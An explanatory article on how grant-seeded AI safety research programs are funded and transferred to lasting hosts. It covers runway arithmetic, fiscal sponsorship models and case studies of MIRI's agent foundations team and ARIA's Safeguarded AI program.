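# Handing over a grant-seeded AI safety research program to lasting institutions

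## What a seeded research program is and what a handover must transfer

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers did not intend. Private donors paid for much of its early growth. Typically, a donor picks a problem that few people study and pays the first researchers to work on it. A seed grant is the first substantial grant that starts such a group, and the founding funder is the donor or agency that gives it. The researchers and their activities together form a seeded program.

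A seed grant runs for a fixed term. When it ends, the researchers still need an employer and somebody has to maintain their software. A handover transfers a program's people, money, duties and assets to an institution that can continue without the founding funder. The host is the institution that employs the researchers or holds their funds.

### How a funder starts a subfield

A funder can start a research program with a meeting. In 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024, hosted a workshop on whole brain emulation (reproducing the workings of a brain in software). The workshop led to a roadmap for the subject a year later. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that the field stayed small but grew steadily, and that many of the original participants met again at a follow-up workshop in 2023.

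Workshop participants return to their old jobs afterward, so funders also pay for fellowships, which let researchers try the new problem for a few months. PIBBSS, an initiative that brings academics from fields such as physics, neuroscience and law into AI safety, supported about 50 researchers on three-month fellowships in its first years. It also kept six longer-term "affiliates" in-house. It roughly estimated that one more fellow cost $30,000 for three months and an affiliate cost $50,000 for six. One alumnus, the neuroscientist Adam Shai, later founded the research organization Simplex.

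First salaries and pilot projects often depend on small grants. EA Funds, a group of donor funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs, and that many institutional funders don't make grants that small. Its Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and August 2026, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

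Funders give larger sums when there is a team to spend them. *Project Tailwind* is an open call from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, for people to found new AI safety organizations. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the online grants platform Manifund, the call offers $200,000 to $2 million before the seed stage, $2 million to $20 million as seed money, and more after that. Approval can be very fast. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

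### Why few others pay

A subject this new seldom gets ordinary research funding. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer work with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline. The Future of Humanity Institute began with none of these. Its initial money came from one donor, James Martin, through the Oxford school then named after him, which supplied 60% of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016. To cover costs, the staff also took grants for topics they thought less relevant.

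Companies have weak reasons to fill the gap. Coefficient Giving (2025), a funder making the case for its own role, argues that a developer gains immediately from a more capable system, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people. This explains why companies underinvest in safety research. The large AI companies do employ safety researchers, but they choose problems that bear on their own products.

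Governments have begun to fund AI safety research, but on narrow terms. AI Forge, a joint program of two US research agencies, offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million, and only US universities can apply. Specialist donors change their priorities. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor who gave the initiative $25,000 in 2024 observed that the main funders of technical safety work had moved toward applied research, leaving fewer sources of funding for speculative work.

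The field as a whole is no longer short of money, but that does little for a program whose problem interests only one of the large donors. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. EA Funds now considers organizations scarcer than money.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. For 2026, Manifund expects AI safety funding of about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million through Longview Philanthropy, $100 million each from Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, and $64 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It expects $20 million to $45 million each from Lightcone Commons,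 the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Coefficient Giving accounts for a little over half of the total, which counts some money twice. Several of these donors' fortunes also rise and fall together. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next large wave of funding depends on the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI.

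### An imaginary program and its budget

Suppose a founding funder gives $6 million over three years to start research on one neglected safety problem. The program has ten people and spends $2 million a year, or $200,000 per person, on salaries, computing, travel and administration. The scale is realistic. PIBBSS once asked for $3 million to run for 18 months, also $2 million a year, with an average of seven technical staff and a fellowship for 20 people.

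The program needs a legal entity to receive its grants. In the United States, most nonprofit research groups operate as charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which frees them from federal income tax on their charitable work and lets donors deduct their gifts. These charities are either private foundations, which are usually funded by one person, family or company, or public charities. Public charities normally qualify through broad support from the public or government, though universities and some others qualify because of the kind of institution they are. A private foundation can give to a public charity with little formality, but it must closely monitor how most other recipients spend its grants. A program without charitable status therefore often works inside a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers the money for it.

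Grants also differ in how the recipient may spend them. An unrestricted grant, also called general support, can fund any part of the recipient's charitable work, while a restricted grant pays only for the purpose the donor named. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, received both kinds from Coefficient Giving in 2026, according to its *Funders* list. It received $600,000 for computing and $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers, then $22.7 million in general support in October.

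Overhead is the part of a grant that pays for shared costs such as accounting, legal work and offices. The Foresight Institute, a small funder in the field, caps it at 10%. Of the $6 million, the host would receive $600,000 if the 10% is calculated on the whole amount, but about $545,000 if it is calculated only on the direct costs of research, which would be about $5.45 million ($6 million divided by 1.1).

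Runway is the number of months an organization can operate on the money it holds:

runway = money held ÷ monthly spending

The imaginary program spends about $167,000 a month, so the $2 million left at the end of its second year gives it 12 months of runway. Restrictions can shorten this. If $600,000 of the balance can be spent only on computing, which costs $25,000 a month, that money will last two years. The other $1.4 million must cover the remaining costs of about $142,000 a month, and will run out in just under ten months. The runway estimate depends just as much on which monthly spending figure is used. PIBBSS told donors that $20,000 bought "a month of runway", but that is about an eighth of the monthly rate in its $3 million request and presumably covered only a core operation.

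### What has to change hands

The host employs the researchers, and the funder is not a party to their contracts. In late 2023 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, and the institute closed in April 2024. A program that changes hosts needs a new contract for every person. Foreign staff may also need new visas, since many work visas are valid for only one employer.

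Unspent restricted funds sit in the accounts of the host, which cannot freely pass them on for another use. Open Philanthropy gave the same institute £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. According to Sandberg, much of it stayed unspent because the faculty had little capacity to hire and later froze hiring. A seed grant agreement can settle in advance whether an unspent balance moves with the researchers, stays with the host or returns to the donor.

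Intellectual property and code usually belong to the employer of the people who wrote them. When 80,000 Hours (2025), a career-advice organization, left its parent charity, it split into a company that houses its programs and staff and a charity that takes donations and owns the intellectual property. Open-source software is easier to transfer because anyone may already copy it. In May 2026 Anthropic handed over development of Petri, its open-source tool for testing the behavior of AI models, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs mainly gained the duty to maintain the tool and the right to decide what goes into the next version.

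Access to data and computing depends on agreements the host has signed. Epoch AI's data center tracker loses its value unless someone keeps updating it, so a new host would take on a running cost along with the dataset. Donated computing can be restricted to a location. Nvidia has committed computing it values at $250 million over five years to research in the United Kingdom on the safety and security of AI agents, and a British team that moved abroad might lose its share.

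Student supervision has to stay within a university because only a university can award the degree. In 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute began funding doctoral students in departments from law to zoology. A doctorate often outlasts a grant. If a student joins the imaginary program at the start of its second year and needs four years, they will finish two years after the seed grant ends, and someone with a university post has to supervise them until then.

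A program's name carries a reputation that may not survive a handover. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its managers declined to give the name to the team that took over its niche. Their August 2026 announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, explains that the track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, by Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, supports this view. The charity would not apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one because the team and the scope had changed, so keeping the name would probably not have preserved the rating.

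Authority over the research agenda is the hardest item to write into a contract, because a host that controls hiring and legal risk already influences what its researchers study. The Future of Humanity Institute's AI governance team, its largest, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund described a milder form of the same pressure. Grants to individuals and companies, or for work close to policy, created legal risk for CEA, the fund's host, and over time the fund adjusted its choices to what CEA could handle, though the outgoing head thought CEA's caution was reasonable.

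When CEA prepared to leave Effective Ventures, the charity that hosted it, it expected to need 12 to 24 months for new legal structures, staff, visas and intellectual property. If the imaginary program's transfer took that long, it would have to begin between the end of the first year and the end of the second to be complete when the three-year grant runs out.

### Where the parts can go

A program has six kinds of destination:

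- A fiscal sponsor can take in the staff and the money without a new legal entity.
- A new charity gives the researchers their own board and the full burden of administration.
- A company can sell services and raise investment, if the research has customers.
- A university offers students, and sometimes permanent posts.
- A government body can pay from taxes and may have legal powers, but it sets its own priorities.
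- An existing laboratory, commercial or nonprofit, can absorb a team into work already under way.

A handover can divide a program among several institutions. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left. They assigned about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, where several funders allocate grants together. The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, the successor at EA Funds. Applications moved to other funders only if the applicants had agreed. Some managers continued part-time at Lightcone Commons and a third fund.

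The imaginary program could divide in a similar way. Two researchers take university posts and supervise the students, two join an AI company, and six form a new charity that keeps the code and the name. At $200,000 a person, the charity has to raise $1.2 million a year instead of $2 million, but it no longer has a say in what the other four work on.

A new host may not be permanent either. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), a charity that hosts several projects, expects to wind down in 2026 or later, according to its *Trustees' Report* (2025). The Meridian Institute (no relation to Meridian Labs) administered the AI Safety Fund, a grant program of the industry's Frontier Model Forum, until the institute announced its closure in 2025 and the Forum took over.

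### Handover, renewal, exit and closure

A renewal is a further grant from the founding funder. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than twice Coefficient's support over the previous four years. A renewal gives a program more time and can pay for a later handover, but the program still depends on its founding funder.

Exit means that the founding funder stops paying, and closure means that the program stops operating. Either can happen without the other. By Sandberg's account, which he admits is not impartial, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed because of its host's decisions, although it still had donors. Its closing statement points to AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centers that now pursue the same questions.

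A handover requires a recipient that takes on the work and could continue it without the founding funder, though that funder may go on paying for a while. Whether the work survives is a separate question. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving transferred its program of career-change grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organization, along with money to run it. BlueDot took on the work immediately, but it is harder to judge whether it could continue without Coefficient Giving, which provided at least $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot says it has raised.

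## When a handover has succeeded, and when a program should end instead

It takes some years to find out whether a handover has worked, and the answer depends on what the funder wanted to keep. The organization, the researchers' careers, the research question and the ability to train newcomers can each outlast a seed grant, but they don't always survive together. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute no longer exists, but its former AI governance team continues under another name.

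### Four tests

Two years after the seed grant ends is a sensible time to judge the handover. For the imaginary program, this is the end of the fifth year. By then any leftover money should be gone, and most people will have either settled into a position or left the field. The funder and the program should agree on the thresholds before the first payment, because afterward everyone involved has a reason to prefer whichever test the program passes.

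A handover passes the organization test if the entity that took over the program still operates and received less than half of its income from the founding funder in the last financial year. The imaginary program's six-person charity needs $1.2 million a year, so more than $600,000 would have to come from elsewhere. Annual accounts and the funder's list of grants are usually enough to check this. The test is weak on its own because an organization that has moved on to a different problem can still pass.

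The careers test covers everyone the program employed on the last day of the grant. It measures how many now have paid work on the same problem or a closely related one, at any institution, and how many months each person spent without pay. Some departures are normal. If 10% of researchers leave a field every year, about eight out of ten remain after two years (10 × 0.9² = 8.1). The imaginary program would therefore pass if eight remained, but if only five did, that would suggest the transfer had driven people out.

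The handover of the research question has succeeded if anyone has published new work on it in the past year with money from someone other than the founding funder. Citations are not enough, since researchers often cite work that nobody is continuing. The program has also succeeded if work on the question stopped because somebody answered it.

The training test counts people who entered the subject after the seed grant ended and now do independent research in it. If one person leaves a ten-person program each year, the program needs one such newcomer a year to stay the same size. This test takes the longest to produce a result, because a doctorate may take four years and a funder may see only students after two. Short courses help with recruitment, but their attendees are not yet researchers.

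A donor who wants AI to be safer cares about the research question for its own sake and about the other three as means of pursuing it. A handful of stubborn people can keep working on a question for a few years, but the work will end with their careers unless someone trains successors.

### Agent foundations after MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest nonprofits in AI safety, employed a team on agent foundations for years. Researchers in this field try to build the theory needed to predict how a very capable AI system would behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. Some of them study when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its safety-relevant properties, or equivalently, when one intelligence can trust another that it can't predict in detail.

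Two of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, set up the team and "sponsored" it within the institute. Although it began without an outside seed grant, it depended on their support much as a grant-seeded program depends on its funder.

That support faded in 2024. MIRI (2024) announced in its April newsletter that its top priority was now public communication and policy. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. In June, MIRI reported that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough.

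MIRI's leaders had considered two ways to keep the team but decided against both. They could have changed its focus, or made it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, another research project.

Either choice would have been reasonable. Sponsorship would have given the researchers a legal home from the first day, so they would have needed to find only funding. But they would have stayed inside an organization with little hope for their work, and some donors who liked the research might have avoided a group tied to MIRI's political campaign. Money was probably not the obstacle, since MIRI still had about two years of reserves at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024).

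The researchers lost time and income because of the change. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone to the decision process, and then to grant applications and job searches. He had no grant yet and was asking readers for monthly donations. If all ten people in the imaginary program lost half their time for six months in the same way, they would lose 2.5 person-years, or $500,000.

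Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) as a possible new home and applied for money on behalf of several of the researchers, but it did not receive much. AFFINE does not appear in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants paid mostly by the investor Jaan Tallinn. The only former team member with a program on that list is Sam Eisenstat, with $103,000 through MIRI and Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor.

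A year later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) included $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for its work on algorithm design, both through Ashgro. That $244,000 would pay for little more than one person-year at the imaginary program's rate of $200,000. The fund recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat's own program, half through MIRI and half through Ashgro, so MIRI continued to receive money for one former team member's research after declining to sponsor the team. In the same round, the fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI itself, most of it on condition that MIRI raise matching donations.

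AFFINE turned to training and held a one-month seminar near Prague from April 28 to May 28, 2026, with 30 places and Demski among the mentors, according to its *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*. Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* lists a budget of $180,000 for the seminar, or $6,000 a participant, and about $1.6 million for a full fellowship program.

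By early September 2026, Demski, Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, all formerly at MIRI, were colleagues again, on a new team at Resolution with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. Resolution is a nonprofit that wants to use AI to speed up alignment research. Coefficient Giving funds it, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the new team means to continue the work in the spirit of the old one. Its current projects deal with concepts, trust and legitimacy, and the foundations of game theory.

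About 26 months passed between the team's departure from MIRI and this announcement, so the usual two-year check falls in the right place. The four tests give different results:

| Test | Result in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Organization | MIRI passes, but it no longer employs the team. The team itself had no organization of its own for about two years. |
| Careers | At least three former members have paid work on the same question. Demski had a period without a salary. |
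| Research question | It passes. Individuals continued the work on small grants, and a team is now pursuing it. |
| Training | It is too early for a pass. AFFINE has run one seminar, and Resolution's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later. |

In 2025 the team had no shared employer, yet anyone who looked only at MIRI's accounts would have judged the handover a success. The lack of a shared employer would by itself have suggested failure, although Eisenstat had funding for the work and others were paying for related research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), for instance, lists Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents among its *Funded projects*.

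The training result deserves the most caution. AFFINE reported that participants gave an average score of 9.1 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend the seminar, but that measures how much they valued the month. The organizers asked for no research output because they believe pressure for quick results pushes newcomers toward easier problems. Some participants wanted to work in governance or communication rather than research. A better measure will be how many of the 30 participants are doing their own theoretical work in 2028.

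### The argument for a permanent home

MIRI's decision raises the question of whether the team should have had a permanent home at all. Many people in research funding assume that a good program ought to last. The assumption rests on four premises:

- The problem will outlast the grant.
- Nobody else will do the work by default.
- The institution will stay on the problem.
- Keeping the program alive costs less than starting it again later.

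#### Will the problem outlast the grant?

Most open questions in science have been open for longer than any grant lasts, and a theory of how intelligent agents behave looks likely to take decades, but AI may not leave that much time. Gillen, while founding a team to do this research, concedes that it is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) arrives soon, and thinks that efforts to delay or stop the race toward it generally deserve higher priority. MIRI's leaders reached the same conclusion and stopped funding this research.

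A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let q be the chance, each year, that events make the research pointless, and suppose that a funder commits money for n years and can't take it back. If the first year is certain to be useful, then:

expected useful years = (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) ÷ q

A ten-year commitment to the imaginary program costs $20 million. If q is 5%, the funder can expect 8.0 useful years at about $2.5 million each. At 30%, the funder can expect 3.2, at about $6.2 million each.

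The defender of permanence can reply that nobody knows q, and that the research is most valuable if AI development slows down. MIRI hopes for a halt long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward, and such a halt would do little good if nobody had kept working on the problem. This is a good argument for keeping the research going, but not for committing ten years of money in advance. A funder who can stop at the end of any year loses at most the current year's $2 million when the question becomes pointless.

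The problem may also change instead of disappearing. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, according to a summary of his June 2026 interview with Reed (2026). A program designed around the weaknesses of current models could then have secure funding for research that is out of date.

#### Will anyone else do the work?

A seeded program was necessary because companies and academic funders had weak incentives to support the research. That does not mean the program will still be necessary five years later, because other researchers may enter the subject and AI systems may learn to do the research themselves.

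Automation is now a serious objection even in theoretical work. Demski told AFFINE that a recent Claude model had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, and he could keep making progress with it. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to find out how much AI could speed up its research, though Gillen doesn't know how much it will help.

AFFINE's organizers reply that AI is much better at solving a well-defined problem than at finding the right one to define. Developers can train AI on proofs and code because these give a clear signal of success, which a better way of framing a question does not. The organizers add that people find it hard to judge intellectual work they couldn't do themselves, so somebody has to understand the subject even if AI does most of the work. The reply is plausible, but it comes from people who raise money to train this skill, and it describes current AI systems.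 It also supports a smaller program than the usual case for permanence does, because if AI does the well-defined work, a few people may be enough to choose the questions and check the answers.

Before renewing a grant, a funder can test this premise by asking which of the program's results from the past year outsiders also obtained, or could have obtained with the latest AI models at a modest cost. If that is true of most of the results, the money would do more good elsewhere.

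#### Will the institution stay on the problem?

MIRI is a clear counterexample, because it had money, staff and a long history with the subject and still moved on to other work. Its leaders did what they believed would reduce the danger. That makes the example more worrying for a funder, since carefully selecting well-meaning leaders would not have prevented the change.

The opposite failure is an institution that continues after its work has lost its purpose. Salaried staff have an incentive to believe that their problem still matters, and a board seldom votes to close an organization that can pay its bills. An institution can also keep its name and donors while its research moves toward whatever is easiest to fund. The organization test doesn't detect either problem.

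Legal restrictions can help prevent a program from ending too early, but not from continuing too long. A founding document can limit a charity to a narrow purpose, and a grant can be restricted to that purpose. Such terms might have kept money flowing to agent foundations at MIRI, but they would also force a charity to continue research that its own experts considered hopeless. A fixed review date, on which the board must decide again whether to continue, addresses both problems with modest effort.

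Resolution does not guarantee permanence either. Gillen expects the team to disagree at times with the rest of the organization's priorities, and stresses that joining does not mean endorsing everything Resolution does. The researchers are again a small theoretical group inside an institution with a broader strategy. If Resolution's leaders lost confidence in the work, the events of 2024 could happen again.

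#### Is it cheaper to keep a program than to restart it?

A program that closes loses its contracts and its shared habits, and its members take other jobs. Restarting means finding and training people again. The comparison depends on how likely it is that anyone will want to restart. Keeping a program alive is the cheaper choice if:

yearly cost × years of waiting < chance of a restart × cost of a restart

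Suppose two of the imaginary program's ten researchers could preserve its knowledge for $400,000 a year, a restart would cost a full year's budget of $2 million, and there is a 50% chance that someone will want one. The expected cost of a restart is then $1 million, so keeping the two researchers on is cheaper for up to two and a half years, and keeping all ten is cheaper for up to six months.

These figures leave out the research the two people would do in the meantime, which favors keeping them, and what they might have achieved on a more urgent problem, which favors letting them go. Both are hard to estimate, but the calculation shows that keeping a small core is much easier to justify than keeping a full program idle.

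The agent foundations case offers some evidence. Over two years the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $940,000 in total for AFFINE and Eisenstat's research, which is less than six months of the imaginary program's budget. Other money must have supported some of the researchers, and part of the $244,000 for AFFINE may have gone to people who never worked at MIRI. Still, three former colleagues were available when Resolution could hire them, without a permanent institution in between. Planning on this would be risky, because the researchers were unusually committed to their subject and nobody in June 2024 could have counted on a large new employer two years later.

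#### What to do when a premise fails

A program should end if its problem has gone away or if others now solve it just as well. If the problem remains and only the institution has lost interest, the people should move elsewhere, as the agent foundations researchers eventually did. If the research is worthwhile but a full program costs too much to maintain, the funder can pay to keep a small core of it going, or for a careful record that would make a restart cheaper.

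### ARIA's Technical Area 2

ARIA, which funds high-risk research with British public money, had to make this kind of decision before its new institution existed. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began as an attempt to use powerful AI systems without having to trust them. People would write a mathematical model of, for example, an electricity grid, and specify precisely what counted as safe. An AI system in a secure environment would propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that it met the safety conditions. A checker would verify the proof before anyone used the proposal.

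ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. Technical Area 1 would build the software for writing models and checking proofs, Technical Area 2 would adapt advanced AI models to the task, and Technical Area 3 would try the system in real industries. The machine learning work had four goals: to help experts write the models, to reason about them reliably, to verify that a plan was safe, and to train control systems that could switch to a safer backup when verification failed.

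ARIA thought such capabilities would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it wanted a new institution to look after them. It expected from the start that this institution would not depend on ARIA alone. *Request for EOI TA2* (August 2024) said that ARIA strongly expected, among other things, money from at least one other source before the program ended.

In April 2025 ARIA offered £1 million in total to up to five small teams, which would spend three and a half months planning the institution. It warned in the call for these plans, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), that it might fund none of them. The main competition opened on June 25, 2025. ARIA's second *Safeguarded AI* call (2025) offered a single grant of £18 million, on strict conditions, for work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

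ARIA required the host to be a nonprofit in the UK with strong cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. Companies and universities could not host the work directly because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. They could, however, help create an affiliated nonprofit if it had a separate board and legal structure.

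Applicants also needed outside commitments of at least £3.6 million (20% of ARIA's grant), which donors could make conditional on ARIA's award. They had to explain how they would find long-term funding and become independent of ARIA. Because the institution might drift, ARIA also asked how applicants would make essential features, such as nonprofit status, as permanent as possible, and how they would stop a restructuring or a successor organization from taking the intellectual property away from the original mission.

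These terms covered much of what a founding funder can settle in advance, but with the minimum outside commitment, five-sixths of the institution's £21.6 million would still have come from ARIA. If it spent the ARIA grant evenly, it would have needed to replace £9 million a year within two years of opening. It would have failed the organization test when the grant ended unless it had already found several large donors or customers.

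Applications to ARIA closed on October 1, and on November 28 the agency explained that it had stopped the selection. In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David "davidad" Dalrymple said he had told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody, because a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the program began. He now expected many of the necessary capabilities to appear soon "by default". One colleague suggested stopping immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

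ARIA decided that the companies developing the most advanced AI would provide much of the machine learning, so £18 million of public money would buy something that was about to exist without it. The premise that nobody else would do the work had failed, but Dalrymple said that ARIA's conviction in the overall vision was unchanged.

Dalrymple's published evidence was fairly general. He pointed out that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. This supports a forecast of rapid progress in software and research tasks, but it is weaker evidence about the abilities that Technical Area 2 needed, such as building a model of a power grid that represents uncertainty correctly. ARIA did not publish an estimate for each of the four goals.

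The £18 million went to Technical Area 1. That was more than the £14.2 million ARIA had offered in early 2025 for two of the area's four parts, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had earlier founded PIBBSS, had succeeded Dalrymple as director. That month, she confirmed in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis, that ARIA had moved the money into a larger and faster effort to build open-source tools for mathematical modeling and proof.

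The reasoning behind the transfer is sound if the forecast is right. When AI systems can produce huge amounts of software, ways to check it become scarce, and better AI makes a good checking tool more valuable. ARIA also plans to release the tools openly so that AI companies can train their models on them. The tools can benefit from the companies' progress, which would have made the planned institution redundant.

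The change also affected the rest of the program. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as energy grids and turned its applications work toward cybersecurity, although existing projects would run to their scheduled end. It also renamed the applications work Technical Area 2, so that label refers to different things in documents from 2025 and 2026. ARIA now accepts cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis from companies, universities and nonprofits.

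ARIA stopped before much had been committed. It had set aside £1 million for the planning teams, about 6% of the grant it then withheld. No researcher had left a job to join the new institution, and donors who had made conditional promises could keep their money. Applicants had, however, put work into full proposals of up to 50 pages. If ARIA had reached the same conclusion a year later, it would have had to deal with staff under contract and would have faced much the same choices as MIRI did in 2024.

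However, ARIA had also wanted the institution to be a secure organization, with a board answerable to a public mission, that would decide who could use powerful capabilities. Faster AI progress may let AI companies produce those capabilities, but it does not supply that kind of control over them. Dalrymple's explanation addressed the research but not this part of the plan.

The planned institution was also meant to take over maintenance of the Technical Area 1 software in August or September 2027, when the developers' work was due to end. Without the institution, no one has been named to take over the larger toolkit. Ammann lists the toolkit's maintenance, documentation, standards and governance among the questions that ARIA has yet to answer, and the program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

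## Fiscal sponsorship: working inside another charity

Fiscal sponsorship, which MIRI's leaders considered for their agent foundations team, is the quickest way to give a program a legal home, because the sponsoring charity already exists. A program can use a sponsor at the start of a seed grant, before it has its own organization, or at the end, while its researchers look for somewhere permanent.

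### From a donation to a salary

Suppose a foundation wants to pay for one researcher in the imaginary program for a year, at $200,000, and the program works inside a sponsor that charges 8%.

1. The sponsor reviews the program, decides that the research furthers its own charitable purpose, and signs a sponsorship agreement with the program's leaders.
2. The foundation signs a grant agreement with the sponsor, naming the research as the purpose of the money.
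3. The foundation pays $200,000 into the sponsor's bank account. The sponsor now owns the money and records it under the program's name.
4. The sponsor keeps $16,000 as its fee, which leaves $184,000.
5. The program's leaders choose a researcher, and the sponsor hires them. The $184,000 has to cover salary, payroll taxes, benefits, travel and computing.
6. The sponsor reports the spending to the foundation and includes it in its own annual tax return.

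The researcher still pays income tax on the salary, according to the *FAQs* of Ashgro, which specializes in AI safety projects. Ashgro gives project leaders an online portal that shows how much money they have left, but it makes the payments itself.

### The two main legal forms

American lawyers label the forms of sponsorship with letters from Gregory Colvin and Stephanie Petit's book *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways to Do It Right*. *The Models*, a summary of the book's third edition, distinguishes the forms mainly by whether the project is a separate legal entity and who receives the donations.

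The six steps above describe Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, in which the program is legally part of the sponsor. In Model C, the project is a separate person or organization. The sponsor approves the project in advance, raises or accepts money for the project's purpose, and passes the money on under a written grant agreement. The project's own organization pays the researcher's salary and must account to the sponsor for what it spends.

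| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The sponsor | The project's own organization |
| Who owns the work | Usually the sponsor, while the relationship lasts | Usually the project, though the agreement can provide for joint ownership |
| Who carries liability | The sponsor | The project |
| Who can stop the project | The sponsor's board can close it or replace its leaders | The sponsor can withhold grants on the terms of the agreement, but the project can continue on other money |

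A Model A program answers to a board it didn't choose. When the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was sponsored by Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that also hosts outside projects, it described itself as accountable to Rethink Priorities' board. The sponsor's legal limits also apply to the program. A US charity can't support candidates for office and can do only limited lobbying, so Ashgro, another sponsor, turns down election campaigns and restricts work on legislation.

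Many programs set up a committee to guide their work. Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* recommends making that committee an internal body of the Model A sponsor, even if its members are the same people who negotiated the agreement. The sponsor's insurance can then cover the members. Program leaders can still be personally liable if they break the sponsorship agreement, according to a guide from the Astera Institute, a science funder.

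Model C requires more care in fundraising. If the project asks donors for gifts to itself, the sponsor looks like only a channel for the money, and the donors may lose their tax deduction. People from the project can instead ask on the sponsor's behalf, for the charitable purpose. Nonprofit Law Blog adds that a Model C sponsor typically can't give general support, because the recipient isn't bound by the rules for charities. The sponsor has to pay for specified work and check the reports.

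Model A is the better fit for the imaginary program, which has ten salaries to pay. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Models of Fiscal Sponsorship* recommends it particularly for projects with employees and describes Model C as the form arts projects mainly use. Under Model C, the program would still handle its own payroll and tax filings, so it would save little administrative work. Model C is more useful as a temporary arrangement for a group that has already formed its own organization but is still waiting for charitable status.

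A less common form, Model L, combines features of both. The sponsor owns a limited liability company that houses the project. The company can receive deductible gifts in its own name, and the legal separation helps protect the sponsor if something goes wrong. It might also be easier for the project to leave later, since contracts can be in the company's name from the start.

### Why the sponsor has to control the money

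Donors can't deduct gifts to private individuals. If a sponsor forwarded each donation to whomever the donor picked, anyone could deduct a private gift by sending it through a charity. US courts have long rejected such deductions. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *JCT Description of HR 9721* (2026) cites *Thomason v. Commissioner*, a 1943 case in which a taxpayer could not deduct payments earmarked for one particular child.

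Sponsors rely on a one-page ruling by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), a charity can fund organizations that are not charities without risking its own tax exemption, on these conditions:

- It pays only for specific projects that further its own charitable purposes.
- It retains control and discretion over the use of the money.
- It keeps records showing that the money went to charitable purposes.

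The ruling protects the sponsor's tax exemption but doesn't settle whether the donor can deduct the gift. That depends on whether the sponsor really controls the money, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026).

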